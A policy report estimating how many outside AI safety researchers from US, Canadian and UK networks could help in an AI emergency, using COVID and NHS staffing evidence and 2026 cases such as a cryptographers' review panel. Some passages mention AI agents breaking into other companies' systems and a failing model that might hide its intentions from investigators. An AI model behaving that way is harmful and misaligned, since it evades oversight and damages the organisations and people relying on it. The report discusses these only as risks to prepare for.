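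Little seems to have changed since. When Sherratt and colleagues surveyed the same group in 2024, 14 of the 27 replied. For each of the 12 recommendations, the most common answer was "no change" or "don't know". One respondent wrote that funders and the public had "already lost interest in epidemic preparedness". The inquiry later recommended standard terms for scientific advisers, with payment when the work takes them away from their jobs. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), the government promised to review its terms by 2027, seven years after SPI-M's first meeting on COVID-19, and to write guidance on when universities and companies might receive compensation.

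### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Like the modellers, AI safety researchers would probably be willing to help. Many have spent years worrying about a serious failure, as the modellers had about a pandemic, and some would start work on one before anybody called. They would also bring colleagues. An official who reached the heads of ten good research groups might get more useful work than one who emailed 300 individuals, because each head would know who was free and could supervise them.

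RAMP suggests that volunteers with general programming skills could help too. If a widely used model failed, thousands of people would post their own attempts to reproduce the failure, and many of their reports would be wrong. The volunteers could check these reports from home, using the public version of the model, and pass the convincing ones to the specialists. They might have less spare time than RAMP's volunteers, many of whom were free only because the pandemic had closed their workplaces.

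None of the AI networks has anything quite like SPI-M. SPI-M's chair knew the research community, its civil servants could turn a minister's question into one that modellers could answer, and the group had worked on two earlier emergencies. CIFAR's Research Council looks a little similar because it meets every month, but it advises a charity on research. AISI's research sponsors know their own teams well, but the teams do not necessarily know each other. An institute that phoned its grantees one by one might get 20 separate opinions and have nobody to reconcile them.

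The modellers also had more warning than AI researchers are likely to get. SPI-M first met four days before the UK confirmed a case. LSHTM produced its first important estimate within about ten days of setting up its working group, but its assessment of restrictions in the UK took around seven weeks. That was fast for science, but in an AI emergency the government might have to decide on the first day whether to switch a model off, and ten days later the developer might already have released a fix that nobody else had tested.

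SAGE's participants found their workload manageable for a short crisis but unsustainable over a long one. If an AI emergency lasted a month, most academics could probably postpone their other work and recover afterwards, so pay would matter less, except to small non-profits. A series of failures over two years would be much more like the pandemic.

Researchers would probably find it harder to get access to what they needed in an AI emergency than modellers did in the pandemic. Public bodies held most of the important British data and wanted the modellers' help, but access still took months to arrange. While they waited, modellers could start with published reports of cases in China. AI researchers could similarly start by testing the public version of a model, but they might also need its internal workings, its training records or the logs of what it had done, all of which the developer would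 control. Edmunds advises agreeing the procedures for secure access in advance, along with what would trigger them. For AI, each developer would also have to agree to them.

Competition is also a bigger problem in AI than in epidemic modelling. The modelling groups competed for grants and publications, and they had not caused the epidemic. Some of the best AI testers work for the company that made the failing model, or for companies that would gain customers if it stayed switched off. These testers, like grantees funded by AI companies, would be better placed to suggest tests than to run them. A developer would also be very reluctant to show its logs to a competitor's staff.

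## Emergencies and exercises in which outside AI experts were called

Companies and governments needed outside technical judgement about AI at short notice several times in 2026. In the best-documented case, a panel of cryptographers took two weeks to assess a possible threat to encryption, apparently without help from the US consortium, CIFAR or AISI's grant schemes. The public accounts of the other cases are less detailed and rarely make clear who helped.

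### How the cryptographers' panel came together

Lattice cryptography protects data with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. It is the basis of several NIST standards meant to resist attacks by future quantum computers. In November 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's Claude model found a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, and Anthropic wanted outsiders to assess the attack before publication. These outsiders became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG).

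| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-November | Lattice researchers meet at a workshop at MIT |
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its results with several cryptographers |
| 28 November | The Guardian reports rumours of a breakthrough at AI companies |
| 28–29 November | CIRG's website attracts notice, with a list of members but no statement |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers and CIRG publishes its assessment |
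| 2 December | US agencies reveal that AI companies have privately reported other discoveries |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards |

It is not clear who convened the panel. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced it on X but said it was independent of the company, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026). The CIRG website doesn't name a founder or explain how the group chose its members. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that many of them had attended the MIT workshop and that researchers learned of the finding after it. The first reviewers probably recruited colleagues they had just seen there, which would make the timing of the workshop lucky.

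CIRG's website lists 21 members, 19 of them at universities or public research institutes in the United States, Europe and Asia. They serve in a personal capacity, so their employers have promised nothing. One member works at Carnegie Mellon, a founding member of the US consortium, but this looks like a coincidence because the consortium works on measuring AI systems rather than on encryption. CIRG mentions none of the three networks on its website or in its assessment.

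The panel's yield can't be calculated from this, because we don't know how many people Anthropic or the first reviewers approached, or how many did the work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says only that Anthropic shared the results with "several of us". For example, five people might have spent two weeks on the papers while the other 16 read a draft on the last weekend.

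Anthropic had already consulted outsiders in a similar way that summer. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Before publishing, the company asked outside academics to check the results, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated with HAWK's developers, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). In both cases the company needed people from one small field and could probably find them by asking around.

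The cryptographers knew each other, and Anthropic's results bore directly on their research. Another AI emergency might not fall within a single field. If a model started failing in hospitals, the government would need model testers, hospital computing staff and doctors, who do not attend the same workshops. CIRG may well assemble again for the next scare about encryption, but its success is weak evidence that a pool of experts exists for other kinds of emergency.

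### What the panel could see and what it concluded

The panel saw the results before the public did. CIRG doesn't mention having access to the model that found them or to records of how it worked. It probably didn't need either, because a mathematical argument can be judged from the paper, and Anthropic also published computer-checked versions of its proofs. The remaining question was what the results meant in practice.

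That question needed specialists. For a lattice of fixed rank, meaning a fixed number of structured components, the running time of the new attack grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each component and *c* is a constant that depends on the rank and the details of the algorithm. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. NIST's standards set *n* at 256. Someone who took *c* to be 1, and used logarithms to base 2, would get 256^8, or 2^64 steps, which would be an alarming result. The panel estimated that even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break. Since 2^1000 is 256^125, the exponent must be above 125 rather than 8.

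The attack is therefore far slower than the attacks cryptographers already knew about, which are also far from practical. The standards also get stronger by adding components rather than by making each one larger, so the improvement matters less for them than the formula suggests. But CIRG expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and it left open whether they could ever make it practical.

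The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. This may be how a small group did the work in two weeks alongside their normal jobs. It also means a list of 20 good people with capable models might be more useful than a much longer list was a few years ago.

One reassuring part of the assessment relies on Anthropic's statement that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system. The panel attributed this statement to the company. Outsiders cannot check a claim to have searched and found nothing as easily as they can check a proof, so CIRG asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each.

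The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also recommended continuing the move (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). Practical advice like this is about the most a government could hope for from an outside panel.

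Two weeks is quick for mathematics, but it was too slow to stop the rumours. People claimed on social media that RSA, the encryption used by much of the web, had been broken. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase published a post to reassure its customers. The researchers who could have corrected the rumours had an unpublished paper, and those who spoke to NPR asked not to be named. An institute that shares confidential material with outside experts should probably agree with them in advance on what they may say if some of it leaks.

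### NIST's statement and the discoveries that stayed secret

NIST (2026) published its own view on the evening of 3 December, three days after the panel. It had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but urged organisations to move to them faster. NIST does not appear to have said who did the assessment, though it was most likely its own cryptographers. It has spent nearly a decade running a public competition to choose post-quantum schemes, so it already knew many of the world's lattice specialists. If it wanted outside help, the competition gave it a much better list of people to ask than its AI consortium did.

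By then attention had moved to encryption. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", though the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to new encryption immediately.

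This was closer to a government emergency than the lattice results were, but there is almost no public sign of outside experts in it. The agencies did not identify the affected encryption. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Some of them may be academics whom the government or the companies consulted. Cloudflare's chief executive said that the company, which carries a large share of web traffic, had received a briefing. Cloudflare was also one of eight technology companies that endorsed the official guidance on the day it appeared.

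Experts outside the circle had to rely on public documents and what others told them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, worked backwards from the NSA's guidance and inferred that ordinary computers might be able to attack a common type of elliptic-curve encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was broken, in the cryptographer's sense. Both are good people to ask about encryption, but without access they could offer only an inference and a report from an unnamed source, and a minister could not safely base a decision on either.

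### Who assessed Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software first. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the members. Anthropic also worked with Mozilla, and the model found several serious flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that have since been repaired.

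Amazon, Google and Microsoft were founding members of the US consortium, but they joined Glasswing through Anthropic. They had a strong reason to, because the flaws were in products they sell. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in model credits, many times the £5 million budget of AISI's Challenge Fund. A government that asked the same companies to help with someone else's failing model would be offering them much less.

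AISI independently assessed the model. Testing new models is its ordinary work, so it may not have needed help from its grantees. This is encouraging for the British government, because it could get an answer from people it already employed. But the episode doesn't show what would happen if the same staff had to assess a second model that week.

On 5 May NIST announced that the US centre had also signed agreements on national security testing with the developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

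The case for relying on companies is that they have most of the experts. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies while the government is still catching up. It also says that voluntary information sharing is unlikely to last as the downsides of openness grow. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argues that ad hoc consultation with industry cannot provide emergency coordination or sustained independent assessment.

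The cryptographers' panel is a partial counterexample to the second claim, because an improvised group did produce a useful independent assessment. But the company wanted to be assessed, the panel could answer the question from papers, and no minister had set a deadline. If any of these conditions is missing, the federation's argument looks much stronger. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a different remedy, a national centre to collect information about AI threats. This might at least settle whom a company or an agency should contact first.

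### Agents that entered other companies' systems

The cyberattack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was one of at least two that summer involving AI agents. OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) mentions another, on Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Events like these are the closest so far to an emergency in which a government might call on the three networks.

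Outside experts did react in public. On 30 July, a group of AI leaders argued in a letter (hosted by ARI, 2026) that existing safeguards may be insufficient to stop models from behaving in ways their developers did not intend. In September, a coalition wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to demand mandatory, independent evaluations of advanced models (letter also hosted by ARI, 2026). FAR.AI, a founding member of the US consortium, signed the second letter. So at least one consortium member cared about the incidents and had relevant skills, but in this letter it was campaigning for new rules rather than helping to investigate.

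The letters do not name the investigators. A company that discovers an intruder usually relies on its own security staff and perhaps a security firm on retainer. Outside AI researchers could have joined them under confidentiality agreements, and the lack of published names is poor evidence that none were called. Anyone searching public sources on 20 November would have found no sign of the cryptographers' panel, although several of its members already had Anthropic's results.

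Any researchers who did help may also have been unable to publish everything they found. The MP Liam Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. CIRG published its statement on its own website, which may make its conclusions easier to trust. But it was assessing mathematics that Anthropic was about to release anyway, and a developer has much more reason to control what outsiders say about an attack by one of its models.

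### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the speed of AI development. The government published the four-page letter the next day (AI Security Institute (2026)), and Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs. The directors warned in these passages that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They stressed that they were highly uncertain about this.

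Neither passage includes a request for emergency staff or for powers to call on outside researchers, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The passages are a small part of the letter, so such a request could appear elsewhere in it. The letter is also a warning about the general direction of AI, not an emergency plan, and staffing may have been raised separately.

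In his response, Burnham set out four principles. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. Another was that developers should report incidents rapidly. An expert already working inside a company could examine a failing model's logs sooner than a university grantee, who would first need permission. Burnham did not say where these experts would come from. If they came from AISI's own staff, the institute would have fewer people to test models in London.

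He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. If that continues, the government may need help with many moderate incidents rather than one large one. Repeated requests for help could exhaust volunteers, as the pandemic exhausted the modellers.

### Exercises

CISA ran two AI tabletop exercises in 2024 through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between government agencies and companies. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined event and say what they would do at each stage. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. Scale AI hosted the second, about an AI security incident in financial services, in San Francisco in September.

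Both hosts were founding members of the US consortium, but CISA reached them through its own partnership. The participants practised sharing information and coordinating their responses. This should help a company that notices something odd know whom to tell, but it does little to prepare participants for the technical work that follows.

The playbook that CISA published in January 2025 has the same emphasis. In it, CISA asks partners to report AI-related incidents and weaknesses, provides checklists of what to include, and explains what it may do with the information. Everything in the playbook is voluntary, and a partner could follow it fully by sending prompt, detailed reports without sending a person.

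In Britain the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants the government to regularly test the country's readiness for AI emergencies, with leading AI companies taking part. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it also recommends emergency powers to obtain information from those companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The powers might help outside experts more than the exercises would. The cryptographers could start work because Anthropic chose to send them its papers, but researchers investigating a less cooperative company would need somebody who could make it hand over the logs.

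## Estimating how many people would come in the first week

The three networks together might supply four or five useful people in the first week of an emergency, out of about 1,000 names. This central estimate is partly based on guesses, and the plausible range is from zero to more than 50. The method may be more useful than the estimate, because an institute that has the real lists could replace several of the guesses in an afternoon.

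### Turning organisations and projects into people

The US consortium is the hardest network to count. NIST requires each member to name everyone who takes part, but does not appear to have published the total. If 290 members named three people each, there would be 870 people. The number of organisations may also be slightly too high, because NIST's founding list includes Humane Intelligence under both B and H, and has two entries each for the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo, for different institutes.

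Canada's researchers are easier to count because CIFAR names them. The first ten Catalyst Grants went to 16 people, and the four Alignment Project awards went to four people. The sociotechnical projects have 24 named researchers, and *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) lists 12 members of the two Solution Networks. That makes 56 names, but Ebrahim Bagheri and Zhijing Jin each appear twice, so there are 54 people.

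CIFAR's own figure of more than 55 experts, from January 2026, must include people other than the named researchers, since the programme's 12 projects had only 27 of those at the time. The rest were presumably postdocs, advisers and staff. Each of the first ten grants could support up to two postdocs, who may have more time to help than the professors do, so a planner should ask CIFAR for their names.

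If the Challenge Fund spent its whole budget, the British schemes have at least 105 project leads: 60 from the Alignment Project, 20 from the Systemic Safety Grants and at least 25 from the Challenge Fund. Whole teams are harder to count. Alignment Project grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the project's home page, so the teams probably vary a lot in size. Some researchers also work on more than one project. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects. Ben Van Roy leads one, and John Duchi leads the other, in which Van Roy and Ramesh Johari also take part. An official who assumed three people per project would count six people instead of three.

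### Overlaps and conflicts of interest

Yoshua Bengio is on both the Canadian and the British lists. He holds a Catalyst Grant, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, has an Alignment Project grant. The Alignment Project's website also lists him as an expert adviser. If Ottawa and London both counted on his help, at least one of them would probably not get it.

Four more Canadians (Jin, Yonatan Kahn, Bei Jiang and Linglong Kong) are on both lists because CIFAR funded them as part of the Alignment Project. Jiang and Kong, who are fellows at Amii in Edmonton, will also receive specialised computing resources (Amii, 2026). Removing these five duplicates leaves 1,024 people across the three networks.

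Overlaps with the US consortium are harder to find because its members are organisations. Five of the Canadian programme's researchers work for founding members: three at Cornell, one at Johns Hopkins and one at FAR.AI. Four of the Alignment Project's advisers also have ties to founding members. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, Marcelo Mattar is a professor at New York University, and Sydney Levine is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. NIST would have to check whether any of the nine is named in a consortium agreement.

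Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI were founding members of the US consortium and also back the Alignment Project. A planner should therefore list each person's employer and funders next to their name, though nobody can say who has a conflict until a model fails. A researcher funded by Anthropic should not certify a repair to Claude, but she could probably certify a repair to a Google model. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models as well as their own, so they could have a stake in many failures.

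Conflicts of interest from funding would probably not shrink the British list much. OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects of average size. If an OpenAI model failed and all 12 teams stood aside from judging the repair, 48 of the 60 Alignment Project leads would remain. The 12 teams could still help reproduce the failure, because others can check that work by repeating it.

### The formula

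The number of people who arrive is the number on the list multiplied by the share who get through each of five steps:

arrivals = people × reached × willing × released × cleared to start × suited to the task

"Reached" is the share who see the message and answer in time, and "released" is the share whose employers agree. "Cleared to start" is the share who have completed the paperwork and have computer accounts, access to the model and, where the work needs it, security clearance. "Suited to the task" is the share who can do the particular job and have no disqualifying conflict of interest. Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step, so multiplying the five shares gives the yield.

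Here is a first pass for the 60 Alignment Project leads, with purely illustrative shares.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | – | 60 |
| Reached | 0.8 | 48 |
| Willing | 0.5 | 24 |
| Released | 0.5 | 12 |
| Cleared to start | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Suited to the task | 0.5 | 1.8 |

About two people, or 3% of the list, would arrive within seven days. None of the shares estimated for the five steps is especially pessimistic. Even if 80% of people got through each step, about two-thirds of the list would be lost by the end.

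An average of two also leaves a real chance that nobody comes. If each of the 60 leads independently had a 3% chance of arriving, the chance that none did would be 0.97^60, or about 16%.

The formula doesn't count people the experts bring with them. If each of the two leads brought two postdocs, six people would be working. This is much more likely in Britain than in the US consortium, where a colleague not covered by the agreement would have to wait for an amendment.

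### What happened when the NHS called its former staff

No record exists of a government calling on any of the three AI networks, so the shares of people who would come have to be estimated from other professions. In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England asked former doctors, nurses and other clinicians to return. Few had agreed to anything beforehand, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a latent pool.

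The offers came quickly. Emails in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) show that the nursing regulator had 3,986 applications for its temporary register on the morning of 21 March and 5,633 a day later, before the register had opened.

A month later, England's chief nursing officer asked how many of the nearly 12,000 nurses and midwives on the register across the UK had worked their first shift. Her colleagues could not tell her, because the national system tracked people only until a hospital or other body received their details. In England, 9,841 had joined the register. The NHS's regional teams had passed 2,785 of them to the front line and 483 to NHS 111, the telephone advice service. Between 15% and 20% of those who joined withdrew before that point. Some were self-isolating or did not want front-line work, and others failed the checks or stopped replying.

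*Significant response in plea to retired NHS staff* (2020), a notice from the doctors' legal defence organisation MDDUS, gave the public a more positive account, reporting on 14 April that nearly 5,000 former staff were back on the front line. That total covers every profession, so it could be correct. But if it came from the same national system, it counted people whose details had reached an employer, some of whom may not have worked a shift.

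NHS England's later review of the effort found that 1,007 of 71,000 eligible former nurses worked during May and June, according to The Independent's *Bid to boost nurse staffing in hospitals ahead of coronavirus failed*. Capita, the contractor that handled the register's recruits, took more than 26 days on average to send a nurse's details to a hospital. Hospitals then found that the details didn't include enough about the nurse's skills. The reviewers also heard that the NHS rarely wrote to the people waiting and did not explain the delays, which may have made more of them drop out.

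| Group | Starting number | People who reached the later stage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and midwives on the register in England, April 2020 | 9,841 | 3,268 passed to the front line or NHS 111 | 33% |
| Eligible former nurses in England, May and June 2020 | 71,000 | 1,007 worked | 1.4% |
| Former health staff who had passed checks by July 2020 | 15,245 | 2,140 employed | 14% |
| Everyone on the temporary registers, September 2020 to January 2021 | 49,272–60,811 | 2,208–2,831 employed | About 5% |

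The July figures come from a ministerial answer on the website Parallel Parliament. The answer also lists 8,755 people as "deployed to acute services for employment", but it is not clear how many of them got jobs. The figure of 2,140 seems safer to use because it is close to the employment figures for the following winter.

Those winter figures come from *Witness Statement of Matthew Style* (2024), by a senior health official. Style attributes the low rate to the difficulty of matching people to vacancies, since some could not work the shifts on offer and others did not have the right qualifications. The true rate was probably higher than 5%, because the national data left out people who had arranged their return directly with a local hospital. Over 4,000 clinicians eventually went back to work through the national scheme, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the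 NHS*. That is only about 7% or 8% of the people on the registers.

Many of the others were willing. In HSJ's *Almost 1,300 former NHS staff have returned to work* (2020), a retired consultant said that registering had been quick and easy, but that after receiving a form about skills and availability a week later, they heard nothing more. *NHS* (Whately, 2020), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, gives no average time from application to deployment and notes that each employer made the final decision.

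Scotland had a similar bottleneck. When the Scottish Government published *Health and social care support*, more than 22,000 students and returning workers had come forward. Just over 160 applicants were ready to start, and more than 3,600 returners were still going through checks. The number ready to start presumably rose later, but the early figure is the one that matters for a first-week estimate.

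Offers of help are therefore a poor guide to attendance. A survey that asked these clinicians in February 2020 whether they would help in a pandemic might have predicted the rush of applications quite well, but it would not have predicted the checks, missing details and unsuitable shifts. The gap between offers and attendance is smaller when the work is easy to hand out. In March 2020, 750,000 people volunteered to collect prescriptions, make welfare calls and do similar jobs, and Style reports that over half have been active.

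### Why AI researchers might do better or worse

AI researchers have some large advantages over retired nurses. They are still doing the work, so nobody has to restore a lapsed registration, and they can test a public model from home without risking infection. AISI also knows its grantees much better than Capita knew the nurses. The NHS rates may also be low because the health service needed fewer people than it had feared. The Nightingale hospitals, which the government built for a surge in patients, never had to run at their planned capacity.

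Other differences suggest a lower turnout for an AI institute. Most retired nurses didn't need an employer to release them, but nearly every AI researcher would. The NHS also had thousands of standard jobs and a personnel department in every hospital, while an AI institute would have to create the jobs and find supervisors during the emergency. And the NHS figures cover months, but an AI institute would want people within days.

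The students may be a better comparison than the retired staff. By 30 April 2020 the NHS had deployed 7,048 student nurses and midwives in England, more than twice the number of returning nurses and midwives it had passed to employers about a week earlier. Nearly 4,000 final-year medical students graduated early and joined the NHS during the first wave. The students were already training and their universities were already arranging hospital placements, so there was much less to set up. In an AI emergency, a postdoc whose professor is already helping might similarly be easier to bring in than a more famous researcher whom nobody at the institute has worked with.

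Even among people who turned up, not enough had the right skills. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the recruitment and return schemes did not provide enough critical care staff, according to *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds* by the BMA, the doctors' trade union. The inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems* recommends that surge plans state the number and type of staff they need. The AI networks have published nothing of this kind, so the last factor in the formula has to rest on a guess about what the task would be.

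### Estimates for the three networks

The estimates in the table are for a scenario in which a widely used language model has started to fail and the government wants people to reproduce the failure, measure it and test the fix. Each cell gives low, central and high values.

| | US consortium | Canadian programme | UK schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 870 | 54 | 105 |
| Reached | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.9 |
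| Willing | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Released | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Cleared to start | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Suited to the task | 0.05 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.17 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
| **Arrivals in the first week** | **0.1 / 2 / 33** | **0.03 / 0.6 / 6** | **0.1 / 2 / 18** |

The US consortium has a low value for "reached" because many of the people its members named in early 2024 have probably changed jobs. The Canadian programme is small enough for its co-directors to write to everyone personally.

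The central values for "willing" are close to the two in five who joined the COVID-19 working group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The low values are nearer to the roughly 14% of England's former nurses who had joined the register by late April 2020. The consortium's values are lower than the other two because many of its members joined to help write standards, and some have little to do with AI safety.

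The values for "released" have the least evidence behind them of any in the table. The NHS figures contain almost no information about release, and in the pandemic many universities had closed their buildings and changed their teaching anyway. A university might be less willing to release people if the emergency affected only its computers.

About a third of the nurses on the English register had reached an employer after four weeks, which would suggest a very low value for "cleared to start" after one week. The central value is higher because a researcher can do some useful work on the public version of a model without anyone's permission. The consortium's value is lower because its rules may still exclude national security tests of particular models.

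The values for "Suited to the task" are partly based on counts. In Canada, nine of the 54 named researchers (17%) work on projects close to the task. In the US consortium, perhaps 15 of the 290 organisations (about 5%) specialise in testing advanced models, and some people from other members, such as hospitals and banks, would also be useful. The British value is a guess. The Challenge Fund's subjects are close to the task, but many of the Alignment Project's teams work on theory.

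On the central values, the US consortium would supply about as many people as the British schemes, although its list is eight times as long. The Canadian programme would supply one person or nobody. The three together come to 4.6 people, or 0.4% of the names. That is well below the NHS's 5%, but the NHS had several months. If release in Britain rose to 0.7 over a month and clearance to 0.8, the British figure alone would rise from two people to seven.

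The high estimates require almost everything to go well. Thirty-three people from the US consortium would be a very good result, and NIST would then have to find work for all of them.

### Which factor matters most

Of the factors in the estimate, "cleared to start" is the most worth trying to raise. It has the widest range in all three networks, and an institute can raise it before an emergency by preparing paperwork and accounts. Doubling any factor would double the estimate, so the choice depends on how far each one could rise and how hard it would be to raise.

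If AISI raised its value from 0.3 to 0.6, the British estimate would double from about two people to about four. Doubling the number of projects would have the same effect, but another 105 grants of £200,000 would cost £21 million. Improving "reached" would help much less, since even a perfect contact list would raise the British estimate by only a quarter.

Clearance can move quickly when a government decides it should, as happened in the health service. Style describes a temporary rule that let employers find out within 24 hours whether a recruit was on the lists of people barred from care work. New staff could then start with extra safeguards while the full criminal records check continued. An AI institute could similarly let a researcher test the public model on the first day while it decided whether she could see the developer's logs.

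Security clearance is less flexible because it normally takes weeks or months, so only people who already hold it would count for classified work in the first week. If one in 20 British project leads held clearance, the estimate for a classified task would fall from two people to 0.3. Even that share could be optimistic, because many of the leads live abroad.

For the US consortium, "suited to the task" is the factor with the lowest central value. NIST cannot train a bank's compliance officer to test models in a week, but it can choose whom to call first. At three people each, the 15 or so specialist testing organisations would account for about 45 names, or 5% of the list. If 80% of those people were suited to the task and they were otherwise as likely to come as everyone else, they would make up about two-fifths of the arrivals.

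### Why everyone would want the same people

The calculation is only right if each share describes the people left at that step. Using averages for the whole list could make the estimate badly wrong, because the best people for the task are also the busiest. Suppose 100 people are willing, 20 of them are suited to the task, and employers would release half of the 100. The averages suggest that ten suited people would come. But if employers would release only a fifth of the suited people, because the employers need them too, only four would come.

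An emergency would increase the competing demands on these experts. If a model failed in hospitals and banks, a university with a teaching hospital would want its own experts to check the hospital's systems first. The developer would be hiring outside testers and could pay far more than a government. Its competitors would be checking whether their own models had the same fault. Bengio would presumably hear from ministers in Canada, officials in Britain and many journalists at the same time.

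The NHS found that an emergency can remove staff faster than a call-out adds them. By the end of April 2020, increased sickness absence had outweighed all the extra nursing staff by the equivalent of 3,694 full-time nurses, according to The Independent's account of the review. In an AI emergency, competing demands rather than illness could have much the same effect on an institute.

Some of the factors are linked in ways that would raise the number of people who come. People who have already tested a company's models may be both better suited to the task and closer to having access. Keen researchers may push their universities harder to release them. These links would mostly raise the number from specialist testing organisations, which are a small part of the lists.

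Shared causes also make the result less predictable. The 60 British leads have an average yield of 3%. If the yield were 5% in half of emergencies and 1% in the other half, when everyone else wants the same people, the average would still be about two arrivals, but the chance that nobody comes would rise from 16% to about 30%. For the same reason, the low estimates in the table are more likely than they would be if they required five unrelated pieces of bad luck. One event, such as a fault that affects several developers' models, could lower the rates of release, clearance and suitability together.

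Adding up the three networks has a similar flaw, because it counts some people twice. If all three governments called on the same day, the Canadians on the British list could not work full-time for both Britain and Canada. They could sensibly do one piece of work and send it to both governments, but neither government should then count them as working only for it.

### How much AI agents could add

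The estimates count people, and a person with good AI agents can do much more than one without. Agents can write the code for a test, run thousands of variations overnight and sort the results by morning. How much this helps depends on the share of the work that agents can take over, *a*, and how many times faster they do it, *s*:

multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

If agents did 70% of the work ten times faster, each person would get through 2.7 times as much. The four or five people in the central estimate would then do the work of about 12. Even if the agents did their share instantly, each person would get through only 3.3 times as much, because people would still do the other 30% at their usual speed.

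The cryptographers' panel of November 2026 gives some idea of that remainder. Even with help from AI models, the specialists took two weeks to decide what the new attack meant for the encryption people actually use. An AI emergency would raise many similar questions, such as whether a hospital is safer with the model on or off.

Agents would help an institute's own staff just as much. If AISI moved 20 of its technical staff onto the emergency, the same multiplier would let them do the work of 54 people, while the two outsiders from the British schemes would do the work of about five. Agents may therefore reduce the need for extra people, and the outsiders most worth calling would be those who know something that nobody at the institute does.

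All of this assumes that the agents are trustworthy, which is a bad assumption if the failing model runs them. A model that hides its intentions from hospitals might also hide them from investigators who use it. Testers would have to switch to a different model, and one of their first tasks would be to check whether it had the same fault. Some grantees might not have an alternative ready. The Alignment Project can offer teams credits for using AI models, and those credits might be with the company whose model has failed.

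People could keep using the agents and check everything important themselves, but that would use up much of the time saved. If checking halved the share of work that agents could take over, from 70% to 35%, the multiplier would fall from 2.7 to about 1.5. A developer also would not want investigators to feed its confidential logs to a competitor's model. If ministers had already switched off the failing model, testers who relied on it would have to do most of the first day's work by hand.

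## Turning members and grantees into a reserve that can be called

None of the three AI networks seems to have asked its researchers to agree in advance to be called on in an emergency, but British health research funders have. When COVID-19 arrived, researchers activated eight of the nine studies they had kept on standby. An AI institute could start with a better contact list and letters from employers, which cost very little. It could also pay about £120,000 a year to retain 20 people for five days each.

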